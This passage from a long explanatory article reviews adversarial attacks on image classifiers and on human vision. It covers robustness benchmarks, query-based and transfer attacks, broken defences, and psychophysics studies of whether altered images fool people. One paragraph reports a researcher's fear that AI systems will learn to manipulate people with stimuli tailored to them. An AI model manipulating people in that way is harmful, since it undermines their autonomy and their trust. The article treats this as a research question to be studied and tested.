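| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Progress at the top then seems to have stalled. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still ranked MeanSparse first and listed no CIFAR-10 network from after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, but the two sources differ by less than two percentage points. Work continues on small networks, which start from much lower accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the trade-off, lists a 2023 method with 52.1% clean and 24.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of equally small pictures in a hundred categories.

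Robust networks are still substantially less accurate than standard ones on clean images. The best standard network scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10, about six points above MeanSparse. On ImageNet, the best standard network scores 91.0%, while the ten most robust networks in *VanillaBench* average 77.9%. Part of that gap reflects differences in design. Robust networks trail standard ones of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

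Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and computing could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, they estimate E at 0.48, which corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90% under their conversion from loss to accuracy. Their second formula gives an E of 0.52, or a maximum of 87% under the same conversion.

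Both ceilings are long extrapolations. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching what they take to be human performance would require about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

### Three people and GPT-4

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that some attacked pictures no longer have a right answer. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, chose one of the ten categories for each attacked picture and rated their confidence. The three people worked at their own pace, then labelled the clean versions.

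An attacked picture counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. The remaining 727 counted as invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network, and in the others they could not see a clear object.

The study's well-known figure for human accuracy, 90.46%, is partly assumed. The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked pictures they saw. They never saw the other 7,371, which the network had classified correctly, and Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of those right too. They also warn that the figure does not represent how people would do against an attack designed to fool people. An attack on a different network would have produced different pictures and probably a different figure. The figure's match with the 90% ceiling is therefore weak support for either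 number.

The results from three raters show that changes of 8 grey levels can alter what some people see in a 32 by 32 picture, even with unlimited time. But three raters are too few to estimate how often this happens to people in general, and as members of the team they were hardly typical viewers. They also weren't shown pictures with random changes of the same size, so the study cannot separate the effect of the attack's calculated changes from that of slightly degrading the picture.

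Even so, the invalid pictures show a limit of the class-separation argument. One altered photograph of a horse can pass for a dog, although every horse photograph in the training set is more than 54 grey levels from every dog photograph in it. Some photographs are evidently much closer to the border people draw between horses and dogs than to any photograph of the other animal. Yang and colleagues' nearest-picture rule would still label the altered photograph "horse", and a person might call that a mistake.

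### How accurate are people on clean pictures?

In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the three people averaged 64% on the attacked pictures, about 25% lower than on the clean versions. They therefore misread at least 11% of the clean versions, which is about 3% of the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Even if they had made no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures, their clean accuracy on the test set would be at most about 97%.

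This puts people between the robust network, at 93.7%, and the best standard network, at 99.5%. The human figure is too high, since people would surely misread a few of the pictures they never saw.

Tsipras and colleagues anticipated a result like this. They noted that people score below networks on some benchmarks, and suggested that the networks may use fragile features that people ignore. If so, people resemble the classifier that relies on the strong feature alone, which gives up some accuracy for robustness. ImageNet may show the same trade-off, since Reznik and colleagues cite several comparisons in which networks matched or exceeded people there.

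There are more mundane explanations that don't involve fragile features. Under the raters' instructions, "automobile" included SUVs, "truck" meant only big trucks, and pickups were neither. The raters had to learn such conventions from a few lines of text, whereas a network learns them from 50,000 labelled examples. Each rater also had to label 5,258 tiny pictures, so some lapses of attention are likely.

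An experiment could separate these explanations by testing adversarially trained networks on the clean pictures that standard networks label correctly and people do not. If the standard networks' advantage comes from fragile features, the adversarially trained networks should fail on those pictures in particular. If it comes from learning the labeling conventions, they should keep most of the advantage, because they learn from the same labels.

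Whichever explanation is right, human vision doesn't refute the trade-off on CIFAR-10. To refute it, people would have to match the best standard network's accuracy on clean pictures and also withstand attacks computed on their own visual systems. These raters scored at least 2.5 points below that network on clean pictures, and nobody can yet test whether people would withstand such attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* takes human accuracy almost for granted because people supply the labels. But an individual can disagree with the label others chose, as these three raters often did.

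### A limit on a dataset or on vision

A trade-off on CIFAR-10 need not hold for vision in general. In Tsipras and colleagues' bound, the trade-off depends on how reliable the strong feature is. If that feature were right 99% of the time instead of 95%, a classifier could have 99% accuracy on clean inputs and keep all of it under attack. Shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels probably makes the strong features less reliable, because it blurs the shape of an ear or a muzzle and forces the classifier to rely on fainter cues. A person who cannot tell whether a distant animal is a cat or a dog can usually walk closer to see those features more clearly.

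The trade-off also depends on the classification task. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10, but ten times as many categories. Robust networks are 17.5 percentage points less accurate than standard ones of similar design on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.6 points on CIFAR-10. Having fewer examples per category may explain some of the larger gap. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* offers another reason: a network that tells dog breeds apart has to be sensitive to small differences, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

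Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy less when the classes are broad. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 90.3% and raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 82.3%, though the attack could change each pixel by only about one grey level.

None of these results shows that robust cues fall short for every kind of picture and every question, so they don't establish that the trade-off applies to vision in general. People may not need fragile cues to see whether there is a dog in the road. But an expert who tells two species of bird apart by a faint difference in plumage relies on a cue that a small change to the photograph could remove, so she would have to give up some accuracy or some robustness.

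## Why a human brain is hard to attack by optimisation

Elsayed and colleagues computed their altered image of a spider on ten networks, without using anyone's answers, and only then showed it to people. They did this because the usual attacks need a kind of access to the target that attackers don't have to a brain. An attack on a network is an optimisation in which the attacker measures how the network responds to a change, improves the change and measures again, often thousands of times. When the target is a person, some of these measurements are impossible and the rest are slow and noisy.

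### What an attacker on a person lacks

The biggest obstacle to attacking a human brain by optimisation is that an attacker can't compute the gradient. For an artificial neural network, this takes a single backward calculation through the connections. Nobody can do the same for a person because nobody has measured the strength of every connection in a human visual cortex.

An attacker without gradients can still make progress using confidence scores. A network that labels a picture "panda" usually also gives a probability for every category. If a change lowers the probability of "panda" from 0.9731 to 0.9730, the attacker keeps it. A person just says "panda", and can add only roughly how sure she is. Reznik and colleagues offered three levels of confidence for each of two categories, so there were only six possible responses.

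Most networks also give the same scores whenever they receive the same image, whereas people's answers vary, especially when a picture is ambiguous or shown briefly. Human vision therefore already has some randomness, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) points out that adding random elements to a network is an easy way to impede an attacker who estimates gradients from scores.

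People also respond much more slowly than machines. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019, *HopSkipJumpAttack*), while Reznik and colleagues' participants completed about ten trials a minute. Elsayed and colleagues' participants each completed 140 to 950 trials in total, fewer than the Google service allowed in one minute.

Querying a network doesn't change it, but people learn, remember and get tired during an experiment. Someone who has seen a hundred altered versions of one picture of a spider knows that it shows a spider and may answer from memory. People also move their eyes, so the pattern of light on the retina differs from one showing to the next.

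An attacker who has a network can run a thousand identical copies, test images on them in private and show the target only the finished one. Hiring a thousand people would also speed up the work, but their brains are not identical, so their pooled answers would describe an average viewer, whose weaknesses may differ from those of any one person.

### The cost of one gradient

The simplest way to estimate a gradient from a system's responses is to change one pixel value at a time. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that takes 150,528 queries, or about 84 hours at two seconds each. The attacker then has to estimate a new gradient after every step. The shortest of Gaziv and colleagues' attacks took 200 steps, which would take almost two years at this rate.

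This assumes that a single query reveals the effect of a change, which is not true for people. Suppose that a picture is so ambiguous that a viewer says "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and that a small change raises the share of "dog" answers to 51%. Over n trials, the measured share has a standard error of

√(0.25/n)

With 10,000 trials, the standard error is half a percentage point. The shift of one point is then two standard errors, about the smallest that counts as statistically significant, and the experiment would miss it about half the time. At two seconds each, 10,000 trials take 5.6 hours and test only one direction of change. Testing every pixel value this way would take about 95 years without a break. This is an underestimate, because changing one pixel value slightly would almost certainly shift her answers by far less than a point.

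The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a change that shifts her answers by ten points needs only 100 trials, or about three minutes. The attacker therefore has to find directions with large effects without testing every direction on her.

### How many queries attacks on networks need

Attackers have much better methods than changing one pixel value at a time. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack uses only the network's final label. It starts from random static that the network misclassifies, tries small random steps towards the original photograph, and keeps those that leave the image misclassified. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, this took about 1.2 million queries per image and found changes about as small as those from gradient attacks. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed only about 7 forward passes and 37 backward ones. A person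 who took two seconds per answer would need about 28 days without a break to answer 1.2 million queries, though Brendel and colleagues note that far fewer are enough if the change only has to be imperceptible.

The Boundary Attack wastes the information in rejected steps. Chen and colleagues use it to estimate a gradient. They first find an image on the border between right and wrong answers, then try B random changes around it and compute

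(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu) · u

Here x is the image on the border, u a random direction, and δ the size of the trial change. φ is +1 if the network misclassifies the result and −1 if it does not. The attacker adds the directions that cause errors and subtracts the others, so the average points slightly towards the true gradient. By a rough calculation, 100 trial changes in 150,528 dimensions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match. That is still ten times better than a single random direction, and the attacker repeats the process many times.

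*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) used the network's scores instead. The attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that reduces the correct category's lead over the highest-scoring other category. With no pixel value changed by more than about 13 grey levels (an ℓ∞ limit), it fooled a ResNet-50 after 73 queries on average, and half the successful attacks needed no more than 11.

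The table gives results for ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs. The distances for the first two attacks are medians, while the Square Attack was limited to a distance of 5 and failed on 0.7% of images. The last column shows how long a person would take to give the same number of answers.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | ℓ2 size of the change | Time at two seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
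| Boundary Attack | label | 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.8 hours |
| Boundary Attack | label | 20,000 | 2.71 | 11 hours |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | label | 1,000 | 9.75 | 33 minutes |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | label | 5,000 | 2.30 | 2.8 hours |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | label | 20,000 | 0.84 | 11 hours |
| Square Attack | scores for all categories | 616 on average | 5 | 21 minutes |

If people answered as consistently as networks do, attacking a person at an ℓ2 budget below 3 would take no more than an afternoon. Attacks probably need fewer queries now, since *ADBA* (2024) reports a label-only attack that clearly outperformed four earlier ones on six networks. The number of pixels is therefore not the main obstacle to attacking a person.

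Noise is a much greater obstacle. Suppose a trial change that points towards an error would make a network err every time but makes a human viewer err only 51% of the time. Each of her answers is then about 1/2,500 as useful as a network's for estimating the gradient. A batch of 100 queries becomes 250,000, which would take almost six days, and the 5,000-query attack would take more than nine months without a break.

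Even 51% may be too generous, because Chen and colleagues use tiny trial changes. The size of each change, δ, is the current distance from the original image divided by the number of pixel values. At a distance of 9.75, each value changes by about 0.00004 grey levels. A network can process such fractions, but an ordinary screen shows only whole grey levels. An attack on a person would need much larger trial changes, which give a less accurate gradient wherever the border between answers is curved.

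### Searching a smaller space

An attacker can reduce the number of queries by searching fewer directions. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their attack, which alters square patches of pixels, needed 73 queries on average, while an otherwise similar attack that altered scattered pixels independently needed 401. Squares work well because these networks first apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, and a uniform patch can shift a filter's output more than scattered changes can. Andriushchenko and colleagues also describe attacks that search only the directions in which photographs vary most, or the inputs of a network that generates images.

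Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to find pictures on which two robust networks disagree. Their search adjusted 130 numbers and tried 22 candidate pictures per round for up to 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 pictures. Testing each of 130 directions on a person for a one-point shift would take about 30 days, compared with 95 years for 150,528 directions.

But a smaller search space may not contain the changes the attacker needs. If a person's weaknesses were fine patterns spread across the whole picture, searching with large squares would miss them. Searching with an image generator has a different drawback, because a small step in its inputs can change many pixels at once and alter what the picture shows, so a new answer may not be an error. Restricting the search more makes a failed attack weaker evidence that the person is robust.

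Another way to make the attack easier is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target, without querying the target itself. Elsayed and colleagues gave each of their ten surrogates an extra first layer to make it more like a person. This layer blurred the image as the eye does away from the centre of gaze.

An attacker can also combine a surrogate with queries. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used a surrogate's gradient to choose which random steps to try, and so needed far fewer queries than the plain Boundary Attack. To attack a person, someone could compute gradients on 20 networks and use the person's answers only to choose among them. If each gradient shifted those answers by about ten points, testing all 20 would take 2,000 trials, or a little over an hour.

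The success of an attack through a surrogate depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the person. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 robust networks on pictures designed to make other robust networks disagree. On average, the 17 networks agreed with individual viewers on 67% of answers, while viewers agreed with one another on 81%. Changing a picture along a surrogate's gradient may therefore have little effect on a person.

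### What broken defences suggest about people

The strongest argument that human brains could be fragile without our knowing it comes from networks that looked robust only because attackers could not compute useful gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on making gradients useless, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly.

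The defences hid their gradients in three ways. Some converted pixel values into discrete codes, so most small changes to the input had no effect and a few had a large one. Others added randomness, so a gradient computed on one run was wrong for the next. Others put the image through many rounds of computation, over which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. Brains have features similar to all three. Neurons either fire or do not, their firing varies when the same picture is shown again, and feedback connections process the same picture repeatedly.

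One defence resized and padded every image at random. The network kept 32.8% accuracy in the strongest test by the defence's designers, who called an attack that covered more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced the accuracy to zero, with changes of no more than 8 grey levels. Averaging takes little compute on a network because each run yields a whole gradient, and ten runs per step were enough against another random defence. A person's choice between two categories yields at most one bit, so the same method would take far longer on a person.

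Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust merely because attacks on it take longer. By the same reasoning, the 95 years needed to test every pixel value on a person is not evidence of how small a change would fool that person. They also point out that a single successful attack breaks a defence, so its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. Anyone who claims that human brains are robust has to show the same of brains.

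Attacks that use only the final label avoid the problem of hidden gradients. Brendel and colleagues tested one such attack, the Boundary Attack, against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. On handwritten digits, the attack fooled the defended network with changes only slightly larger than those that fooled an undefended one. This kind of attack would be the right test for people too if it did not need so many queries.

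We cannot infer from the broken defences how likely human vision is to be fragile, because their designers had added them to networks already known to be fragile. Nobody has shown that human vision is fragile underneath its noise and feedback. Athalye and colleagues also could not reduce the accuracy claimed for the two of the nine defences that used adversarial training.

The defences do show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments on people, for example, answers looked stable at an ℓ2 budget of 30 until the image changes came from a robust network instead of a standard one. The earlier stability was due to a weak attack, whether or not the new answers count as errors.

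### Weaknesses that only one person has

Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each observer may be vulnerable to small changes to an image that would fool nobody else. If so, even a perfect model of the average viewer would miss these vulnerabilities, and an attacker would need a model of that particular observer's brain.

A standard network's weaknesses are only partly shared with other networks. Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes computed on one standard network affected it more reliably than they affected a second network that differed only in its seed, the random starting point for training. The gap was smaller between robust networks. If people differ from one another more than two networks with different seeds do, each person could have more weaknesses that others don't share.

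Most experiments would not detect adversarial examples that fool only a few people. If a change to an image always fooled one viewer in a hundred and never fooled the others, it would raise the group's error rate by one percentage point, which would look like an occasional lapse of attention. Gaziv and colleagues pooled their participants' answers, and they list as an open question which human vulnerabilities everyone shares and which differ from person to person.

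Looking for weaknesses specific to one person requires testing her many times, then showing the changes that fooled her to other people. No participant in Elsayed and colleagues' study completed more than 950 trials, which would be enough to detect a shift of about three points, but no smaller, for a single direction of change. The idea that people have such individual weaknesses is therefore nearly untested, and the failure of attacks designed to work on everyone is only slight evidence against it.

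### Networks under the same handicap

The best reply to the hidden-fragility argument is to give networks the same protection that people have. Gaziv and colleagues accept that nobody can run a white-box attack on human vision, so they compare people with a second network that has the same design as the one they used to compute the image changes but was trained from a different seed. The attacker gets no gradients, scores or query answers from this second network, and so knows no more about it than about a person.

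Changes computed on one standard network also fool a second standard network that the attacker had no access to, but people barely respond to them. Lack of access alone therefore cannot explain why people resist these changes.

The reply is that the handicaps are not equal. The two networks have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, differing only in their random starting points. No existing model is nearly as similar to a person as these networks are to each other. Using the first network to attack the second is more like using one person's brain to compute an attack on her identical twin, which nobody has tried.

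Elsayed and colleagues cite cases in which changes also transferred between less similar systems, fooling networks with a different architecture or different training pictures, and even a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. These cases weaken the rejoinder, since they show that transfer does not require two systems to be near-copies. But the targets were far more like the source networks than a brain is. When Elsayed and colleagues tested their own changes on two networks outside the original ten, the changes succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time. Both networks had designs already among the ten and had learned from ImageNet.

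A network can also resist transferred changes and still be fragile. Mądry and colleagues found that white-box attacks fooled their network more often than transfer attacks did. A person might likewise resist changes computed on standard networks but have weaknesses that only an attacker with access to her brain could find. The equal-handicap comparison shows that people do not share most of the weaknesses of standard networks, but it does not show whether they have others.

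Researchers could test this rejoinder without human subjects. They could build a series of networks that differ more and more from the source network, first in training pictures, then in architecture, then by adding feedback connections and learning from video. They would use white-box attacks to confirm that every network in the series is fragile. If image changes designed to fool the source network also fooled the most dissimilar networks, people's resistance to those changes would be good evidence that people are less fragile than these networks. If the changes stopped fooling the more dissimilar networks, even though those networks are also fragile, people's resistance would be little evidence of robustness.

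## Experiments that show altered images to people

When people see images altered to fool neural networks, how much their answers shift depends heavily on which networks the attacker used and what people are asked.

### A glance at one picture

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a fifth of a second of random patterns to interrupt further processing. The viewers then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. In the main condition, the experimenters added a change to each picture that pushed networks towards the wrong category and altered no pixel value by more than 32 grey levels. In a control condition, they turned the same change upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of distortion the same but broke its match with the picture. The upside-down change altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5%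 of images.

People made more errors when the change was upright than when it was inverted. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and puts the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 showed this effect.

In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, viewers had to choose "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the experimenters had altered towards "dog" by up to 40 grey levels. They chose the targeted animal more than half the time, so the change did more than degrade the picture. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

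Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had really fooled their viewers, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original animal. Their evidence for the spider that many viewers took for a snake was an email survey of 13 participants. A later experiment gave 50 people unlimited time for the cat-and-dog task, and the error rate was still 13.5% with the adversarial change, compared with 8.9% in the control condition. Some of the effect may therefore not depend on time pressure. Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that changes this large sometimes cover the parts of an animal that people need to see. If so, the extra errors don't reveal a specific weakness in the viewer, because the picture has lost some of its content.

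### Two altered copies, with no time limit

To test smaller changes, Veerabadran and colleagues switched from asking people to name a picture to asking which of two altered copies of it looked more like, say, a cat. People saw the copies side by side for as long as they liked. The changes were limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three versions of the experiment. The percentages below are 95% confidence intervals for all four limits together, and 50% would mean the changes had no effect.

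| The two copies | How often people chose the copy that networks found more cat-like | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 53–55% | One change may simply sharpen the picture and the other blur it |
| Another object made more cat-like, and a copy with the same change mirrored | 55–57% | One change may be easier to see than the other |
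| Another object made more cat-like, and a copy made more truck-like | 55–57% | People may interpret such an odd question in different ways |

The last version gives the best evidence that people respond to the content of the change. In some blocks of trials, a person might see two copies of an omelette image and choose which looked more like a cat. In other blocks, the question was which looked more like a truck. People's choices between the same two copies depended on the question, so a general preference for the cleaner copy cannot explain them.

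The effect at 2 grey levels was tiny. People chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, while a network not used to compute the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Each participant completed 96 trials, not counting attention checks. If these were split evenly among the four limits, the 52% figure is based on roughly 9,300 answers, about the number needed to detect a shift that small. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, say that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

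Participants read in the instructions that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, so some may have tried to guess what a machine would say. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often anticipate the labels that networks give to adversarial images, even ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. But in the experiments with paired copies, the two copies differ only in their calculated changes, so even a participant who was guessing what a machine would say could beat chance only by picking up something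 from those changes.

A bigger limitation is that these experiments had no wrong answers. Neither copy of the omelette shows a cat, and one copy may really look slightly more like a cat than the other. When participants named single altered pictures, they made few errors even at 16 grey levels. The experiments show that people and networks share some sensitivities but don't provide adversarial examples for people.

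In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, draws a more worrying conclusion. He fears that AI systems will learn to manipulate people with stimuli tailored to them, and he takes the results as a sign that human brains may be susceptible. A two-point bias in a choice that feels arbitrary is weak evidence for manipulation on that scale, though the bias grew with the size of the change to the image.

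The effect also depended on the kind of network used to compute the changes. In a further experiment at 16 grey levels, participants compared images altered using convolutional networks, which apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, with images altered using self-attention networks, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture. They judged the self-attention images more like the target category about 61% of the time. The self-attention changes also contained more edges, and participants tended to choose the copy whose change had more edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

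### No effect on judgments in a brain scanner

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, found that adversarial attacks had no effect on people's answers. Fourteen people lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They saw 48 pictures of faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each, and pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same broad class, animate or inanimate, as the one before. Two attacks made a standard network label every picture "gibbon". People's accuracy was 97.5% on the clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% on the attacked ones, and 99.2% on pictures with random noise. None of these differences was statistically significant.

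The task made errors unlikely. Half the pictures showed human or animal faces, and a gibbon is also animate, so a participant who mistook a face for a gibbon would still have answered correctly. The attacks had a limit of 48 grey levels, but one of them stopped as soon as the network classified the picture as a gibbon, so its changes were probably much smaller. With only 14 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a drop in accuracy of less than about two points.

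The brain scans differed between conditions. In several visual areas, the attacked pictures produced activity patterns resembling the network's responses to clean pictures. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas register the attack and that a later stage corrects for it. But people's brain responses to the clean pictures did not significantly resemble the network's responses to the same pictures, although that match would be expected. The scans may have been too noisy to show where any correction happens.

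### Changes computed on robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether human answers seem stable only because the attacks come from the wrong networks. They computed image changes using four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, at a range of budgets, they computed one change that drove the network away from the correct category and eight that each drove it towards a different incorrect category.

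The nine categories were dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The 119 participants, whom the researchers recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no interrupting pattern afterwards. They then had as long as they liked to choose one of nine buttons. A session contained 100 test pictures, along with unaltered photographs and simple shapes. Errors on the shapes served to estimate γ, the share of trials on which a person answered at random, and the researchers corrected each measured rate p̂ accordingly:

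p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

The average γ was 4.9%, at which a measured rate of 58% becomes 60%, so the correction makes little difference.

At a budget of 30, changes from the standard network hardly affected people, while those from the network trained with a budget of 3 moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. For comparison, people misnamed 11.6% of clean photographs and 13.4% of photographs with random changes of size 30, according to the supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

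The targeted changes were also effective, leading people to choose the attacker's target category 60% of the time at a budget of 30. On clean photographs, people chose each wrong category about 1.5% of the time on average (an 11.6% error rate spread over eight wrong categories), below the 11% expected from random guessing. As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a real photograph from the target category, up to the same budget, and this had no effect.

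Much smaller budgets had some effect. The probability that people chose the target rose above 10% at a budget of about 9, or an average change of 6 grey levels per value. With the network trained at a budget of 10, it rose above 10% at a budget of about 11. Changes from the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people much less, so the effect depended on how the attacker's network was trained as well as on the size of the change.

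A larger budget cannot explain why Gaziv and colleagues found a larger effect than Elsayed and colleagues had in their earlier experiments. Changing every value in a 224-by-224-pixel image by 32 grey levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 49, so Elsayed and colleagues' changes could be larger than Gaziv and colleagues'. Yet they raised errors by only a few points, even though viewers had less than half as long to look. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison.

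People still resisted these changes better than robust networks did. The attacker needed about twice the ℓ2 budget to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust network. Gaziv and colleagues regard their estimates of human sensitivity as lower bounds, because a better model of human vision might produce effective changes that their networks did not.

Short viewing times do not explain the results. In a separate test at a budget of 20, the researchers varied the viewing time from 17 to 800 milliseconds. People abandoned the original category at largely the same rate between 100 and 800 milliseconds. The researchers did not run this test at a budget of 30 or let people look for as long as they wanted.

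### Is the new answer wrong?

Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label of the original photograph. They suggest that human vision has previously undetected kinds of "bugs", and they call the nearby images "wormholes" because a small change to the image leads to a very different percept. But if the change draws a faint dog over a photograph of a cat, it has changed the image's content, and "dog" may be correct.

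They treat a budget of 30 as small mainly because two photographs in their dataset are typically about 130 apart. This comparison is a misleading guide to whether a change of 30 could make a picture show another animal, because much of the distance between photographs comes from differences in background, lighting and position. An attacker who wants to add a dog does not need to change any of these.

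A budget of 30 allows a substantial drawing. An attacker who shifts the red, green and blue values of each altered pixel by 51 grey levels, a fifth of the full range, can alter 7,500 pixels. That is 15% of the picture, enough to draw the eyes, muzzle and outline of a dog. The blending control does not rule out such a drawing. Blending uses much of the budget to fade one background into another, so its failure shows only that it is an inefficient way to add a dog.

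Gaziv and colleagues' results with images of random static favour the content-change interpretation. Static contains no animal to misread, yet after targeted changes at a budget of 30, people chose the target category 70% of the time, compared with 60% when the starting images were photographs from the original dataset. The changes must therefore contain features that people associate with the target animal. However, participants had to pick one of nine animals, and Gaziv and colleagues note that the altered static often looked unconvincing for some categories.

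The test of viewing times also fits this interpretation. If a change misled people only because they looked briefly, they should recover when they look longer, as most of Elsayed and colleagues' viewers apparently did. People should still see a dog after 800 milliseconds if the change added a visible one. But a persistent flaw in human vision would also make the effect last, so the test cannot distinguish a content change from a lasting error.

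*L-WISE* (2024), which uses similar changes to help people learn visual categories, suggests that the added features could be called "hallucinations" because the objects were never in front of the camera. This follows the scene standard, which would count even a dog painted onto the photograph as a hallucination. *L-WISE* also raises the question of whether changes that strengthen the correct category bring out features already in the picture or add new ones.

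*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that recognisable features occur in the changes that ordinary attacks produce, not only in changes from robust networks. If so, the difference between standard and robust networks may be partly one of degree, with robust networks using more of the budget for features that people can see.

One good objection to treating every new answer as correct is that a change can add a dog without removing the cat, and a picture that shows both has no single right label. When Gaziv and colleagues made pictures aimed at two categories at once, people's answers often divided between the two, so one picture can carry features of two animals. If the cat is still plain to see, a person who sees only the dog has missed something. But when people must choose one of nine buttons, their answers don't show whether they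 saw both animals and chose the more striking one or never noticed the cat.

The dispute affects how much the experiment supports the hidden-fragility view, which predicts that attacks on people will need smaller budgets as attackers' models of human vision improve. Switching from a standard to a robust network did reduce the budget needed for a one-in-ten chance of the target answer, from beyond the tested range to about 9. But a better model of human vision should also make it easier to draw animals that people recognise, so the smaller budget is evidence of hidden fragility only to the extent that the new answers are errors.

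### How to test for content change

A direct test would be to show Gaziv and colleagues' altered pictures, with no time limit, to new viewers who had never seen the originals. They would mark the location of every animal they saw, or report that there were none. If they marked the same dog in the same place, the picture would contain a dog by any ordinary standard. If they found only the original cat after a careful look, the "dog" answers from brief viewing would be errors.

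Experimenters could show viewers who answered "dog" the original image beside the altered copy and see whether they took back that answer or pointed to an added muzzle. It would also help to have artists add a dog by hand, under the same limit on how much the image may change. If viewers responded to the calculated and hand-drawn changes in the same way, there would be little reason to say that the calculated changes exploit a flaw in human vision while the hand-drawn ones depict a dog.

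When the allowed changes are smaller, experimenters could check whether people notice them at all. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used a pilot experiment of this kind to confirm that the noise in its brain-imaging stimuli was too faint for people to detect. Suppose a person could not tell the altered picture from the original side by side, yet reliably gave them different names when she saw them separately. It would be very hard to explain the different names by saying the altered picture showed a different animal.

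Researchers have run only parts of such a test, mostly on other pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues checked that people could still name pictures with changes of up to 16 grey levels, but those people made few errors to explain. Their untimed cat-and-dog task produced extra errors but didn't show whether the change had hidden part of the animal. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose raters also had unlimited time, describe attacked CIFAR-10 pictures both as fooling people and as having a human label that no longer matches the official one. The first description implies that the people were wrong, and the second that the official label was. Gaziv and colleagues report no test in which people could look for as long as they wanted, name more than one animal or compare an altered picture with its original.

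*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), a follow-up on individual differences, also leaves the question open. It describes pictures on the borders between a network's categories, including some categories that Gaziv and colleagues used. Tuning a network to one person's answers improved its predictions by about 2%, and the researchers used such pictures to steer particular people's choices. This is a step towards attacks tailored to one viewer, but steering someone towards "turtle" does not make her wrong if the picture is halfway between a frog and a turtle and has no clear right answer.

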